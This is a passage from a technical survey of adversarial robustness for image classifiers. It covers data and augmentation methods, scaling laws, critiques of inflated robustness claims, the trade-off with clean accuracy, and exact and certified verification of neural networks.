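Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for some kinds of data, a robust classifier needs many more training examples than an ordinary one. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so several groups added photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of small pictures. These photographs have no CIFAR-10 labels, but an ordinary classifier can supply them, and labels made this way are called pseudo-labels.

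*Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) compared PGD-trained networks with and without 500,000 of these images. The networks trained with them showed no robust overfitting, the usual decline in robust accuracy late in training.

In 2020, Gowal and co-authors found that training a WideResNet-70-16 with extra images from outside CIFAR-10 raised its robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87% and its clean accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10%.

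### Why mixing images had not helped

Collecting more photographs is not always possible, so researchers also tried to make better use of the original 50,000. PGD training on CIFAR-10 already used random crops. Three groups, including Rice and colleagues, had tried stronger forms of ordinary augmentation, such as MixUp (which blends two images), Cutout (which blanks out a patch) and CutMix (which replaces a patch with part of another image). These three methods work well in ordinary training, but the groups found no benefit in adversarial training.

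Rebuffi and colleagues found that MixUp, Cutout and CutMix reduced robust overfitting without raising peak robust accuracy. MixUp removed the late decline in robust accuracy, but its peak was lower than with crops alone. Cutout and CutMix only matched the peak reached with crops. Preventing the decline therefore has no benefit when training is stopped at the peak.

The benefit appears with weight averaging. After each update, this technique moves a separate set of weights θ′ slightly towards the current weights θ:

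θ′ ← τθ′ + (1 − τ)θ.

With τ = 0.995, a typical value, the influence of an update halves after about 138 more, so if the network gets worse during training, the average does too. Rebuffi and colleagues compare averaging to combining several networks' predictions, which works best when the networks are equally good. With crops alone, the accuracy of the averaged weights fell slowly after the learning rate dropped. With MixUp, it kept rising and ended higher, although the underlying network was worse.

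If this explanation is right, weight averaging should help CutMix more than Cutout, because Cutout still overfits and CutMix doesn't. It did help CutMix more. CutMix with weight averaging reached 60.07% robust accuracy without outside images, 2.9 percentage points above the previous best.

### Generated images

CutMix still fell well short of the results with outside photographs. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that its images are too similar to the originals. To test this, they made 10,000 images with each method and found the real CIFAR-10 image most similar to each one. Ideally, that image would be as likely to come from the test set as from the training set. The outside photographs came close to this balance, but the mixed and patched images were much more often closest to a training image.

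A generative model trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set can make more varied images. Rebuffi and colleagues tried three such models and got the best results from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step. Training with its images raised robust accuracy to 63.58%, and adding CutMix raised it to 64.20%. CutMix alone added 2.9 points but only 0.6 on top of the generated images, so the two methods largely solve the same problem.

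The quality of the generated images seems to matter more than their number. RobustBench has three results for WideResNet-28-10 with generated images from different studies.

| Generated images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million (Rebuffi and colleagues) | 87.33% | 60.73% |
| 100 million (2021) | 87.50% | 63.38% |
| 20 million, from a better diffusion model (2023) | 92.44% | 67.31% |

The 2023 model was trained on a fifth as many images as the 100-million-image model, but its robust accuracy was almost four points higher and its clean accuracy five points higher. Other details of training may explain part of the difference.

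### Larger networks and more computation

Larger networks help more when there are more images to train on. In Gowal and co-authors' results without outside images, going from a WideResNet-34-20 to a WideResNet-70-16 raised robust accuracy by 0.3 points. With outside images, going from a WideResNet-28-10 to a WideResNet-70-16 raised it by 3.1 points, although that step is also a bigger increase in size.

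Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured these effects together. They trained eight WideResNets, with between 6 million and 316 million weights, on between 5 million and 100 million generated images. They also varied the quality of the images, measured by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images that is zero for a perfect generator. They then fitted the loss under attack with

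loss = A/Nᵖ + B/D^q + E,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. A, B, p and q are fitted constants, and E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited images. Worse image quality raises both B and E. The fit also predicted the results for two generators that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out when fitting the quality terms.

Training a network of size N on D images takes about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations, so with a fixed compute budget, a larger network means fewer images. According to the fit, the best network size grows as the budget to the power 0.48, and the best number of images as the budget to the power 0.52. With 100 times the computation, the best network would be about nine times as large and would train on about eleven times as many images.

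By this measure, the previous best network, a WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million weights, was too large for the number of images it trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same training budget to train a network with 79 million weights on more images. It reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the larger network. Another of their networks reached 71.7% after training only on generated images, although the generator had learned from real photographs.

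Their best network, at 73.71%, trained on 500 million images, with some repeats, and used more than 10²¹ operations.

### A ceiling near 90%

From the fit, Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with a perfect generator and unlimited computation. They estimated that reaching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations. That is several hundred million times the computation used for their best network, and 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of the time would need about 3,000 years to complete it.

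The estimate of 10³⁰ operations is very uncertain. The largest run in the fit used about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations, so the estimate extrapolates by a factor of about four billion. The target is also close to the predicted ceiling, where accuracy hardly changes with computation. If the true ceiling were even a point lower, no amount of computation would reach the target, and if it were a few points higher, far less might be enough. The fit also assumes that researchers keep using the same kind of network and training. It is safer to predict that more computation will soon bring only small gains than to predict when accuracy will reach the ceiling or how much computation that will take.

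Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack to find out why a ceiling might exist. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that can also read images, tried to classify the altered images. The three people were right on about 64% of them on average, and GPT-4 on 44%. The people's average accuracy was 25% lower on the altered images than on the originals, so the alterations caused many of their errors.

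The estimate of human performance, 90.46%, assumes that people would correctly classify all 7,371 images that the network got right. Bartoldson and colleagues then counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four judges named the correct class, or if one judge did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images no longer matched their labels. For 39% of these, the network and most of the judges chose the same wrong class. Without the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49%.

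The study undermines the usual assumption that a change of 8 levels per pixel can't alter what a picture shows. An attacker can fool an ordinary network with patterns that mean nothing to people, but fooling a very robust one may require making the picture look like a different animal. Part of the remaining error on CIFAR-10 may therefore come from the threat model rather than the networks.

However, three judges from the research team are a very small sample. The 727 invalid images are specific to this network, so researchers can't simply delete them from the benchmark when testing another model. AutoAttack also chose the alterations to fool the network, and people might do worse against an attack aimed at them.

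### Two claims of more than 73.71%

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, with 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% under AutoAttack. Amini and co-authors made it by modifying Bartoldson and colleagues' best network after training. When a value inside the network is close to its average, MeanSparse replaces it with the average, which stops small disturbances from passing further through the network.

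This replacement also blocks the gradient, much as rounding does on MNIST. When attackers used an approximate gradient instead, as Athalye and colleagues had against thermometer encoding, accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below the 73.71% of the network without MeanSparse. The same thing happened in two other cases on RobustBench, one on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

| Original network | Robust accuracy without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, best known attack |
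|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Modified WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

The apparent gain from MeanSparse was therefore most likely a failure of the standard test. RobustBench accepts results from stronger attacks alongside AutoAttack, and in April 2026 it ranked Bartoldson and colleagues' network first and MeanSparse second. Bunzel's order differs because he ranks models by AutoAttack alone. The newest models in the ranking date from 2024. Some of Bunzel's figure captions give much lower accuracies, including a maximum of 64% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but his tables agree with RobustBench.

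*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) reports 76.63% robust accuracy at ε = 8 and 86.81% clean accuracy without using any adversarial examples in training, and with about 1/358 of the computation that Bartoldson and colleagues' best network needed. The network consists of simulated oscillators that synchronise with their neighbours, which might stop a small disturbance from spreading. It first learns to predict one altered view of an image from another, without labels, and then trains on labelled images in the ordinary way.

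The 76.63% is not comparable with the RobustBench figures. The oscillators start from random states, so Habibi and colleagues used the version of AutoAttack for randomised models. This version runs two attacks instead of four and, in their test, averaged each gradient over 20 random runs. It omits Square Attack, which they ran separately, measuring 81.81% accuracy.

Their own results show that the true figure is lower. PGD examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 reduced accuracy to 70.59%, six points below the white-box result. An attacker with the weights could use these examples too, so the network's robust accuracy is at most 70.59%, below that of the best min-max-trained networks. A transferred attack that beats a white-box one is also a warning sign of gradient masking.

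The size of this drop is another reason for doubt, because adversarial examples made on ordinary networks are usually weak against a robust one. Such examples lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network by only 1.3 points, compared with 16 for the oscillator network, although Mądry and colleagues used a shorter attack of seven steps. Examples made on a second oscillator network would be a more demanding test, which Habibi and colleagues do not report.

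The robustness is also fragile. Clean accuracy rose to 92.06% and robust accuracy fell to 0.03% when the oscillators rotated in four dimensions instead of two. Two training runs that Habibi and colleagues list with identical settings had robust accuracies of 75.85% and 30.13%.

A version without the randomness scored 76.81% in the same test. The standard four attacks could be run directly on this version, but Habibi and colleagues don't report that result. They acknowledge that stronger attacks might lower their figures. Only they have published tests of the method, and a similar case on RobustBench is a reason for caution. A network that also relied on stable internal dynamics scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but adding examples transferred from the model it was based on reduced this to 64.20%.

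### What robustness costs in clean accuracy

In the table at the start of this section, clean accuracy rises along with robustness, but the right comparison is with ordinary training. Bunzel made that comparison for all 98 defended CIFAR-10 models that RobustBench lists under the ℓ∞ limit. Their clean accuracy averaged 87.49%, 12.01 points below the best ordinary model's 99.50%.

Much of this difference comes from architecture, because the best ordinary models use designs that researchers rarely train adversarially. Bunzel therefore also compared 96 of the models with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design and found an average gap of 7.59 points.

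Only 41 of these comparisons use exactly the same architecture. For the rest, no published figure was available, so Bunzel used a related network. For example, he compared the WideResNet-70-16 with the much smaller WideResNet-40-8, which scores 95.34%. For the exact matches, the gap averaged 7.92 points and ranged from 2.18 to 15.76. The approximate matches therefore don't seem to have exaggerated the loss of clean accuracy.

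An average over all these models is still a poor estimate of how much clean accuracy someone training a robust model today would lose. It includes models from as early as 2018, and four that lost clean accuracy but have robust accuracy below 2% under AutoAttack. The ten most robust models have a much higher average clean accuracy, 93.65%. The WideResNet-70-16 trained on 50 million generated images has a clean accuracy of 93.25%, only 2.1 points below its approximate match.

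That last comparison favours the defence, because the ordinary network was trained without generated images and might also have scored higher with them. Bartoldson and colleagues' network is still 5.8 points behind the best ordinary model in clean accuracy.

Developers can recover some clean accuracy by combining a robust network with an ordinary one. One such combination on RobustBench has 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is 1.9 points higher than that of the WideResNet-70-16 alone, and its robust accuracy is 1.0 point lower.

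### Is the cost inherent?

Researchers disagree about whether better training could eliminate the loss of clean accuracy. Bunzel cites Tsipras and co-authors' *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* for a theoretical argument that the trade-off is inherent. A constructed example shows how such a trade-off can arise.

Suppose each data point has a label of +1 or −1 and one strong feature, also +1 or −1, that matches the label 95% of the time. It also has 100 weak features, each with a mean of 0.25 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is a poor predictor of the label, but the average of all 100 has the right sign 99.4% of the time, so an ordinary classifier will rely on the weak features.

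An attacker who can change each feature by 0.5 shifts every weak feature's average from 0.25 to −0.25 times the label. A classifier that uses only the weak features is then right 0.6% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because a change of 0.5 can't reverse its sign.

In this example, no classifier can achieve both the highest possible clean accuracy and the highest possible accuracy under the attack. An attacked point looks exactly like a natural point of the other class whose strong feature is misleading, so a classifier that gets those rare natural points right must get the attacked points wrong. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can be at most 19% accurate under the attack, however much data it learns from.

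The competing explanation is that robust networks lose clean accuracy because they have too few training examples. In support of this, adding photographs from outside CIFAR-10 to the training set raised clean accuracy by 5.8 points and robust accuracy by 8.7 on the same architecture. Both could not have risen together if robustness alone had caused the low clean accuracy of earlier networks.

The two explanations are compatible, because a shortage of training images can keep a network well below the best possible combination of clean and robust accuracy, while an inherent conflict between the two limits how good that combination can be. On CIFAR-10, the shortage clearly accounted for a large part of the early loss of clean accuracy. The constructed example proves that an inherent trade-off is possible, but it doesn't establish whether photographs have one or how large it would be.

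A direct test would be to train the same architecture with and without adversarial examples on the same growing set of images, and check whether the gap in clean accuracy shrinks towards zero. Bunzel's comparison can't show whether it does, because his ordinary and robust models differ in training data and often in design. He proposes training the missing ordinary networks and evaluating both groups under the same protocol.

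## Verifying a trained network

To certify an image, a program called a verifier has to account for every allowed perturbation at once. For each of the nine wrong classes, it checks whether the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the wrong class's score, stays above zero under all of these perturbations. If all nine margins do, no allowed perturbation changes the network's answer, and the image counts towards certified accuracy.

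Finding the exact minimum of the margin takes a lot of computation, but a proof needs only a lower bound, a number the margin cannot fall below. A positive lower bound proves that the image is safe, but a loose bound can be negative even for a safe image.

### Interval bounds

The simplest method computes the lowest and highest possible value of every unit, one layer at a time. If a unit adds up weighted inputs and a constant b, and each input zᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ, then

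lowest value = Σ (positive wᵢ) lᵢ + Σ (negative wᵢ) uᵢ + b,

highest value = Σ (positive wᵢ) uᵢ + Σ (negative wᵢ) lᵢ + b.

A ReLU unit then replaces any negative bound with zero. For the two-pixel classifier from earlier, with weights (2, −1), image (0.6, 0.4) and ε = 0.1, the score lies between 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 and 2 × 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.1. The lower bound of 0.5 matches the exact worst case. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, note that interval bounds are always exact for a network's first layer, because each pixel can change independently of the others.

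In later layers the inputs depend on one another, and interval bounds ignore this. Suppose an input z lies between 0.4 and 0.6, two hidden ReLU units both copy it, and the score is the first unit minus the second plus 0.1. The units are always equal, so the true score is 0.1. The interval calculation allows the first unit to be 0.4 while the second is 0.6, or the reverse. It therefore gives a score between −0.1 and 0.3, and the proof fails because this range includes negative scores, even though the network is safe.

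*Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) describes a partial remedy. Both units in the example always have positive inputs, so they output z unchanged. Substituting z for each unit gives z − z + 0.1, which is exactly 0.1.

This substitution requires a unit to be stable, meaning that its input keeps the same sign throughout the allowed region. An unstable unit may be on for some perturbations and off for others. On one of Xiao and colleagues' MNIST networks, plain interval bounds left the sign of 70 third-layer units undetermined for an average image, and the improved version left 43, while 32 units were actually unstable. In the first layer the three counts were equal to each other, so the bounds had become looser with depth.

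For an unstable unit, a verifier can enclose the ReLU between two straight lines. If the unit's input v can range from l < 0 to u > 0, its output is at most u(v − l)/(u − l) and at least αv, for any α between 0 and 1. CROWN, a widely used algorithm, uses these lines to work backwards from the score to the pixels, so terms that two units share can cancel.

The lines still lose information. Suppose both units in the example output max(0, z − 0.5) and the constant is 0.04. The true score is then always 0.04. For each unit, z − 0.5 ranges from −0.1 to 0.1, and at z = 0.5 the upper line allows an output of 0.05 where the real output is 0. The verifier must therefore allow for the first unit outputting 0 and the second 0.05, which gives a score of −0.01, and the proof fails again.

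### Exact verification by mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program is a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng and colleagues express a ReLU network in this form by giving each unstable unit a switch a, which is 0 if the unit is off and 1 if it is on. With input v and output h, the constraints are

h ≥ 0, h ≥ v, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ v − l(1 − a).

If a = 0, the first and third constraints force h to be 0, and if a = 1, the second and fourth force h to equal v. Stable units need no switch, and the rest of the network and the ℓ∞ limit are linear. The verifier adds the condition that some wrong class scores higher than the correct one and passes everything to a standard solver. Any solution gives the pixel values of an adversarial example, and if there is no solution, the image is safe.

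In the modified example, the two switches have four combinations. If both units are on or both are off, the score is 0.04. One can be on and the other off only at z = 0.5, where both outputs are zero and the score is again 0.04. The solver can therefore prove that the score is always 0.04, which was not possible with the straight lines.

If the switches could take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints would reduce to the straight-line enclosure. Restricting each switch to 0 or 1 makes the answer exact, but k switches have up to 2^k combinations. The problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Researchers set a time limit for each image and count the image as uncertified if the solver exceeds it. Certified accuracy therefore depends on the amount of computation allowed as well as the network.

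Tight values of l and u rule out many combinations in advance. Tjeng and colleagues compute interval bounds first, then solve a more demanding linear program only for units whose sign those bounds leave undetermined. On one MNIST network, their verifier took 3.5 seconds per image on average. When they replaced l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of |l| and |u|, the average rose to about 4,600 seconds.

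### Splitting uncertain units into cases

Branch and bound combines quick bounds with a search over cases. The verifier picks an unstable unit, divides the allowed region into the part where the unit is on and the part where it is off, and computes a lower bound for each. It then splits only the parts whose bounds are still negative.

One split is enough for the modified example. If the first unit is on, z is at least 0.5, so the second is on too. If the first is off, the second is also off. The score is 0.04 in both cases. This works only if the verifier applies the condition on the first unit to the second. CROWN cannot make full use of such conditions, and older verifiers relied on slow linear-programming solvers to do so.

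*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) adds each condition to the bound with a multiplier β of at least zero. Every such β gives a valid lower bound, so the verifier can take a few gradient steps to try to raise the bound without having to find the best values. The calculation runs on graphics processors, which handle many cases in parallel. On a standard CIFAR-10 benchmark, it was up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with linear-programming solvers.

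Later verifiers reduce the number of cases. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) adds cutting planes, extra constraints that tighten the bounds without excluding any real behaviour of the network. It gets these constraints from a mixed-integer solver, which may run out of time on a large network before it produces any. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2025) instead derives them from cases already proved safe. For example, if the image is safe whenever units 1 and 3 are both off, any adversarial example must satisfy a₁ + a₃ ≥ 1, and the verifier can use this constraint in every remaining case. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) removes parts of the input region that the verifier no longer needs to consider, which reduced the number of cases by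 96% on some benchmarks.

### The distance to the nearest adversarial example

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues used exact verification to measure how much PGD training changes the distance to the nearest adversarial example. They trained two versions of a small MNIST network with 72 hidden units, one with ordinary training and one with Mądry and colleagues' PGD training. For each of ten test images and each of its nine wrong classes, they searched for the smallest ℓ∞ change that would make the network predict that class. They started from an example found by the Carlini–Wagner attack and repeatedly used the verifier to check whether a closer one existed, until they knew the smallest distance to within 0.001.

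The verifier finished on both networks for 35 of the 90 image–class pairs. The average distance on these pairs was 0.039 for the ordinary network and 0.165 for the PGD-trained one, which is 4.2 times as large. This improvement holds against every possible attack.

The sample is very small, however, and on 7 of the 35 pairs PGD training brought the nearest adversarial example closer, by 12.8% on average. The improvement on these 35 pairs is also probably larger than is typical, because the verifier tended to finish on the ordinary network when an adversarial example was close by. Over all 90 pairs, using the closest known example where the verifier ran out of time, the average distance rose from 0.061 to 0.203, a factor of 3.3. This is still well below the usual MNIST limit of 0.3, so an attacker with that limit could fool the PGD-trained network on many images.

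The experiment also tests Mądry and colleagues' conjecture that gradient attacks find nearly the worst perturbation. Carlini and colleagues found that the true nearest adversarial examples were on average 11% to 12% closer to the original image than those an attack found, with or without PGD training. This supports the conjecture for a tiny network, although in many cases the nearest example was 30% or 40% closer. Taking random steps before the gradient search barely reduced these gaps.

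### Certified accuracy of PGD-trained networks

The table shows PGD-trained networks that researchers have verified under the ℓ∞ limit. CIFAR-10 limits are on the 0–255 scale, and the times are averages that include the time to set up the problem.

| Network | ReLU units | ε | PGD accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected (Tjeng and colleagues) | 400 | 0.1 | 90.97% | 90.26% | 4 s |
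| MNIST, convolutional (Tjeng and colleagues) | 4,804 | 0.1 | 95.90% | 92.79% | 136 s |
| MNIST, convolutional (Xiao and colleagues) | 4,804 | 0.3 | 91.64% | 77.99% | 17 s |
| MNIST, CNN-A (Wang and colleagues) | – | 0.3 | 76.5% | 70.5% | 21 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional (Xiao and colleagues) | 6,244 | 2 | 51.58% | 45.53% | 88 s |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A (Wang and colleagues) | – | 2 | 50.0% | 44.0% | 6 s |
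| CIFAR-10, CNN-B (Wang and colleagues) | – | 2 | 65.0% | 46.5% | 32 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional (Xiao and colleagues) | 6,244 | 8 | 31.28% | 7.09% | 156 s |

The times are only roughly comparable, because Wang and colleagues used a graphics processor and the others used ordinary processors. Wang and colleagues also tested only 200 images per network, so their percentages have a sampling error of more than three points. The other rows cover all 10,000 test images.

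For the fully connected MNIST network, the verifier determined whether each test image had an adversarial example within ε = 0.1, so 90.26% is the exact robust accuracy. PGD had missed adversarial examples for 71 images. On Xiao and colleagues' MNIST network at ε = 0.3, accuracy was 91.64% under 40 steps of PGD, but the verifier found more adversarial examples, which showed that robust accuracy was at most 83.83%. An attack can therefore overstate robust accuracy by almost eight percentage points, even for a small network trained with PGD. A stronger test such as AutoAttack might have found some of the examples that PGD missed.

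Splitting into cases allows many more images to be certified on these networks. On Wang and colleagues' MNIST network, straight-line bounds certified 1.0% of the images without splitting and 70.5% with it. In Zhou, Brix and colleagues' later comparison of verifiers, certified accuracy on the same network reached 75.5%, against an upper bound of 76.5% from PGD. On the CIFAR-10 network CNN-B, certified accuracy reached 54.5%, which leaves about a tenth of the images undecided.

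*Veriphi* (Deshmukh, Savin and Arya, 2026) reports a much higher figure of 94% certification on CIFAR-10 for PGD-trained networks at "small perturbations". Certified accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, and even the best min-max-trained network has a clean accuracy of only 93.68%, so the 94% is more likely to be a share of selected images than of the whole test set. It is also not evidence about the usual perturbation limit of 8.

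A verifier that works well under one distance may work badly under another. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) tested adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks under an ℓ2 limit. On two of them, its method certified more than three times as many images as either Wang and colleagues' verifier or Zhou, Brix and colleagues' verifier.

### Networks trained by augmentation

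Carlini and colleagues, Tjeng and colleagues, and Xiao and colleagues did not verify any network trained on FGSM examples or on a fixed set of adversarial examples. For some such networks, attacks already show how high the certified accuracy could be. PGD fooled Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network on every image at ε = 8, so its certified accuracy at that limit is zero. The MNIST network that Wang and Yu trained on frozen examples has zero certified accuracy at ε = 0.3 for the same reason. Their CIFAR-10 network's certified accuracy can be at most 11.35%.

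These limits apply only to the perturbation sizes tested, and a verifier might certify more images at a smaller ε. A verifier might also certify some images for networks trained with one-step attacks from a random start, since these networks can keep more than 40% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10.

Wang and colleagues may already have verified two networks trained by augmentation with fresh PGD examples. The CIFAR-10 networks, labelled "Mix", had certified accuracies of 41.5% and 50.5% at ε = 2, and PGD accuracies of 53.0% and 57.5%. The label may mean that the training loss combined unaltered images with PGD examples. If so, these results suggest that a network can still be certified when its loss includes unaltered images, at least at this small ε.

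### Training for stable units

Tjeng and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues both added an ℓ1 penalty to PGD training for the networks they verified. The penalty pushes many weights towards zero, which simplifies the solver's problem. Xiao and colleagues measured the effect of this and other additions on an MNIST network with 4,804 units at ε = 0.1. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above.

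| Training | Unstable units | Clean | PGD | Certified | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training only | 1,518 | 99.17% | 95.04% | 19.00% | 3,621 s |
| With ℓ1 penalty | 505 | 99.00% | 95.25% | 82.17% | 101 s |
| With tiny weights set to zero | 503 | 98.99% | 95.38% | 89.13% | 31 s |
| With rarely switching units replaced | 278 | 98.94% | 95.12% | 91.58% | 16 s |
| With stability penalty | 101 | 98.68% | 95.13% | 94.33% | 5 s |

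Accuracy under PGD hardly changed, but certified accuracy rose from 19% to 94%. The 19% figure comes from only 100 images, although the solver had an hour per image instead of two minutes. Plain PGD training can therefore produce a network that is probably robust on most images but that this verifier cannot certify.

For the fourth row, Xiao and colleagues replace units that almost never switch. They set a unit's output permanently to zero if it is on for fewer than 10% of the training images, and let its input pass through unchanged if it is off for fewer than 10%.

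The stability penalty in the last row acts during training. For a unit whose input has lower bound l and upper bound u, it adds a multiple of

−tanh(1 + l·u)

to the loss. With bounds of 1 and 3 the expression is almost −1, and with bounds of −1 and 3 it is 0.96. Lowering the loss therefore pushes the two bounds towards the same sign, which makes the unit stable. Xiao and colleagues compute the bounds with interval arithmetic, which fits easily into gradient-based training. Loose bounds can't hide an unstable unit from the penalty, but they may also cause it to penalise some units that are already stable.

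On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, the stability penalty cut the average number of unstable units from 666 to 54 and raised certified accuracy from 7.09% to 20.27%. It also lowered clean accuracy from 50.69% to 40.45% and accuracy under PGD from 31.28% to 26.78%. The verifier found adversarial examples showing that the penalised network's true robust accuracy was at most 22.74%. Without the penalty, true robust accuracy could be anywhere between 7.09% and 31.28%, so the penalty made robustness easier to prove but may have reduced it. At ε = 2, certified accuracy was almost the same without the penalty (45.53%) as with it (45.93%).

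### Why large CIFAR-10 networks are out of reach

The most robust CIFAR-10 networks classify more than 70% of images correctly under AutoAttack at ε = 8. Among the PGD-trained networks above, the highest certified accuracy at the same ε is 20.27%, which Xiao and colleagues reached with a far smaller network.

A larger perturbation limit makes more units unstable. Without the stability penalty, Xiao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks had an average of 360 unstable units at ε = 2 and 666 at ε = 8. Each unstable unit can be active or inactive, so 666 of them have, in principle, about 10²⁰⁰ combinations. Good bounds eliminate most of these, but the bounds get looser as ε grows.

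Both problems are worse in larger networks. A WideResNet-34-10 has about 2.9 million ReLU units, more than 450 times as many as Xiao and colleagues' network. If the same share were unstable, about 300,000 units would be uncertain. The network is also much deeper, so loose bounds in one layer can grow through many more layers. Even on MNIST at ε = 0.3, when Xiao and colleagues used a network with ten times as many units, accuracy under PGD rose from 92.05% to 93.25%, but certified accuracy fell from 80.68% to 59.60%.

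A large network can be verified if nearly all its units are stable. Tjeng and colleagues verified a CIFAR-10 residual network with 107,496 units at ε = 8 in an average of 15 seconds per image, because only about 1,900 units were unstable. Its developers had trained it using bounds on the worst-case loss instead of PGD examples. Its certified accuracy was 22.40%, but its clean accuracy was only 27.07%.

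## Training for certified robustness

Tjeng and colleagues could verify a large residual network because its developers had used certified training, which relies on bounds instead of attacks. Certified training keeps the min-max objective but minimises a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss, whereas PGD training minimises an attack's estimate of that loss.

Training on altered images can also lead to a proof of robustness. Randomised smoothing trains a network on images with random noise, then certifies the majority vote of its answers on many noisy copies of an image.

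### Why an upper bound is safer to minimise

*Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) explains that training to minimise an attack's estimate of the worst-case loss can favour networks on which the attack fails, even if they are no more robust. Suppose two settings of the weights, A and B, both have a true worst-case loss of 1.0, but PGD finds a loss of 0.9 on A and only 0.2 on B because B's gradients are misleading. PGD training then moves towards B. If the provable upper bounds are 1.1 for A and 3.0 for B, certified training moves towards A. Training can exploit an attack's inaccuracy because it makes a network look more robust than it is, but it can't exploit a bound's inaccuracy, which makes the network look less robust.

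To get an upper bound on the loss, the trainer uses the same margin bounds as a verifier. If mₖ is a lower bound on the correct class's score minus the score of wrong class k, the cross-entropy at any allowed perturbation is at most

log(1 + Σ exp(−mₖ)), summed over the wrong classes.

The bounds depend on the weights in a way that a computer can differentiate, so ordinary gradient training can lower this number.

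Training on a bound also makes the network easier to verify. In the verification example, two hidden units both output max(0, z − 0.5), with z between 0.4 and 0.6, and the score was one output minus the other plus 0.04. If both outputs are multiplied by a weight a, they still cancel, so the true score is 0.04 for every a. But the lower bound is 0.04 − 0.05a with straight lines and 0.04 − 0.1a with intervals. At a = 1 both bounds are negative, so both proofs fail. PGD training doesn't favour any value of a, because the loss it finds doesn't depend on a. Training on a bound shrinks a, and the proof succeeds once a falls below 0.8 with straight lines or 0.4 with intervals.

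Here the two units contribute nothing, so shrinking them is harmless. In a real network, units that partly cancel may carry information needed for classification, and certified training shrinks those too. This is one likely reason it lowers clean accuracy so much.

### Two early certificates

Raghunathan and colleagues' certificate covers networks with one hidden layer. It uses the fact that a wrong class's lead over the correct one can grow by at most ε times the largest ℓ1 norm of that lead's gradient anywhere in the allowed region. FGSM uses the gradient at the original image, where the norm may be much smaller. In these networks, the gradient depends on the perturbation only through each hidden unit's slope, which lies between 0 and 1. The certificate allows every combination of slopes, including those that no image produces.

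Finding the worst combination is still a hard problem, similar to MAXCUT, the problem of finding the best way to split a graph in two. Raghunathan and colleagues replaced it with a semidefinite program, a convex problem whose solution is never lower than the true worst case. The program depends on the weights but not on the image, so one solution for each of the 45 pairs of classes covers the whole test set. Solving these programs took about eight hours for a trained network. During training, the researchers used an equivalent form that requires only the largest eigenvalue of a matrix.

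Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, handle deeper networks. They enclose each unstable ReLU between straight lines, so finding the lowest possible margin becomes a linear program. Solving one for every image and wrong class would take far too long during training. However, every linear minimisation has a dual maximisation, and any permitted solution to the dual gives a lower bound on the original problem, even if that solution is not the best one.

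Wong and Kolter show that the dual has the form of a backward pass through the network. The pass starts from the difference between two class scores and works back through the weights. At each ReLU, it multiplies by 1 if the unit is always on, by 0 if it is always off, and by u/(u − l) if the unit is unstable, meaning its input can range from l < 0 to u > 0. At the pixels, it subtracts ε times the sum of the absolute values that arrive there, as in the exact formula for a linear classifier. Each unstable unit can lower the bound further. The method computes l and u for every hidden unit in the same way, one layer at a time.

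The table gives accuracies on MNIST at ε = 0.1. Certified accuracy is calculated with the bound used to train each network, or with Wong and Kolter's bound if the network had ordinary training.

| Network and training | Clean | PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ordinary | 98.93% | 18.32% | 0% |
| Convolutional, Wong and Kolter | 98.20% | 95.89% | 94.18% |
| One hidden layer, Raghunathan and colleagues | 95.8% | 85% | 65% |
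| One hidden layer, Wong and Kolter's method | – | 78% | 74% |

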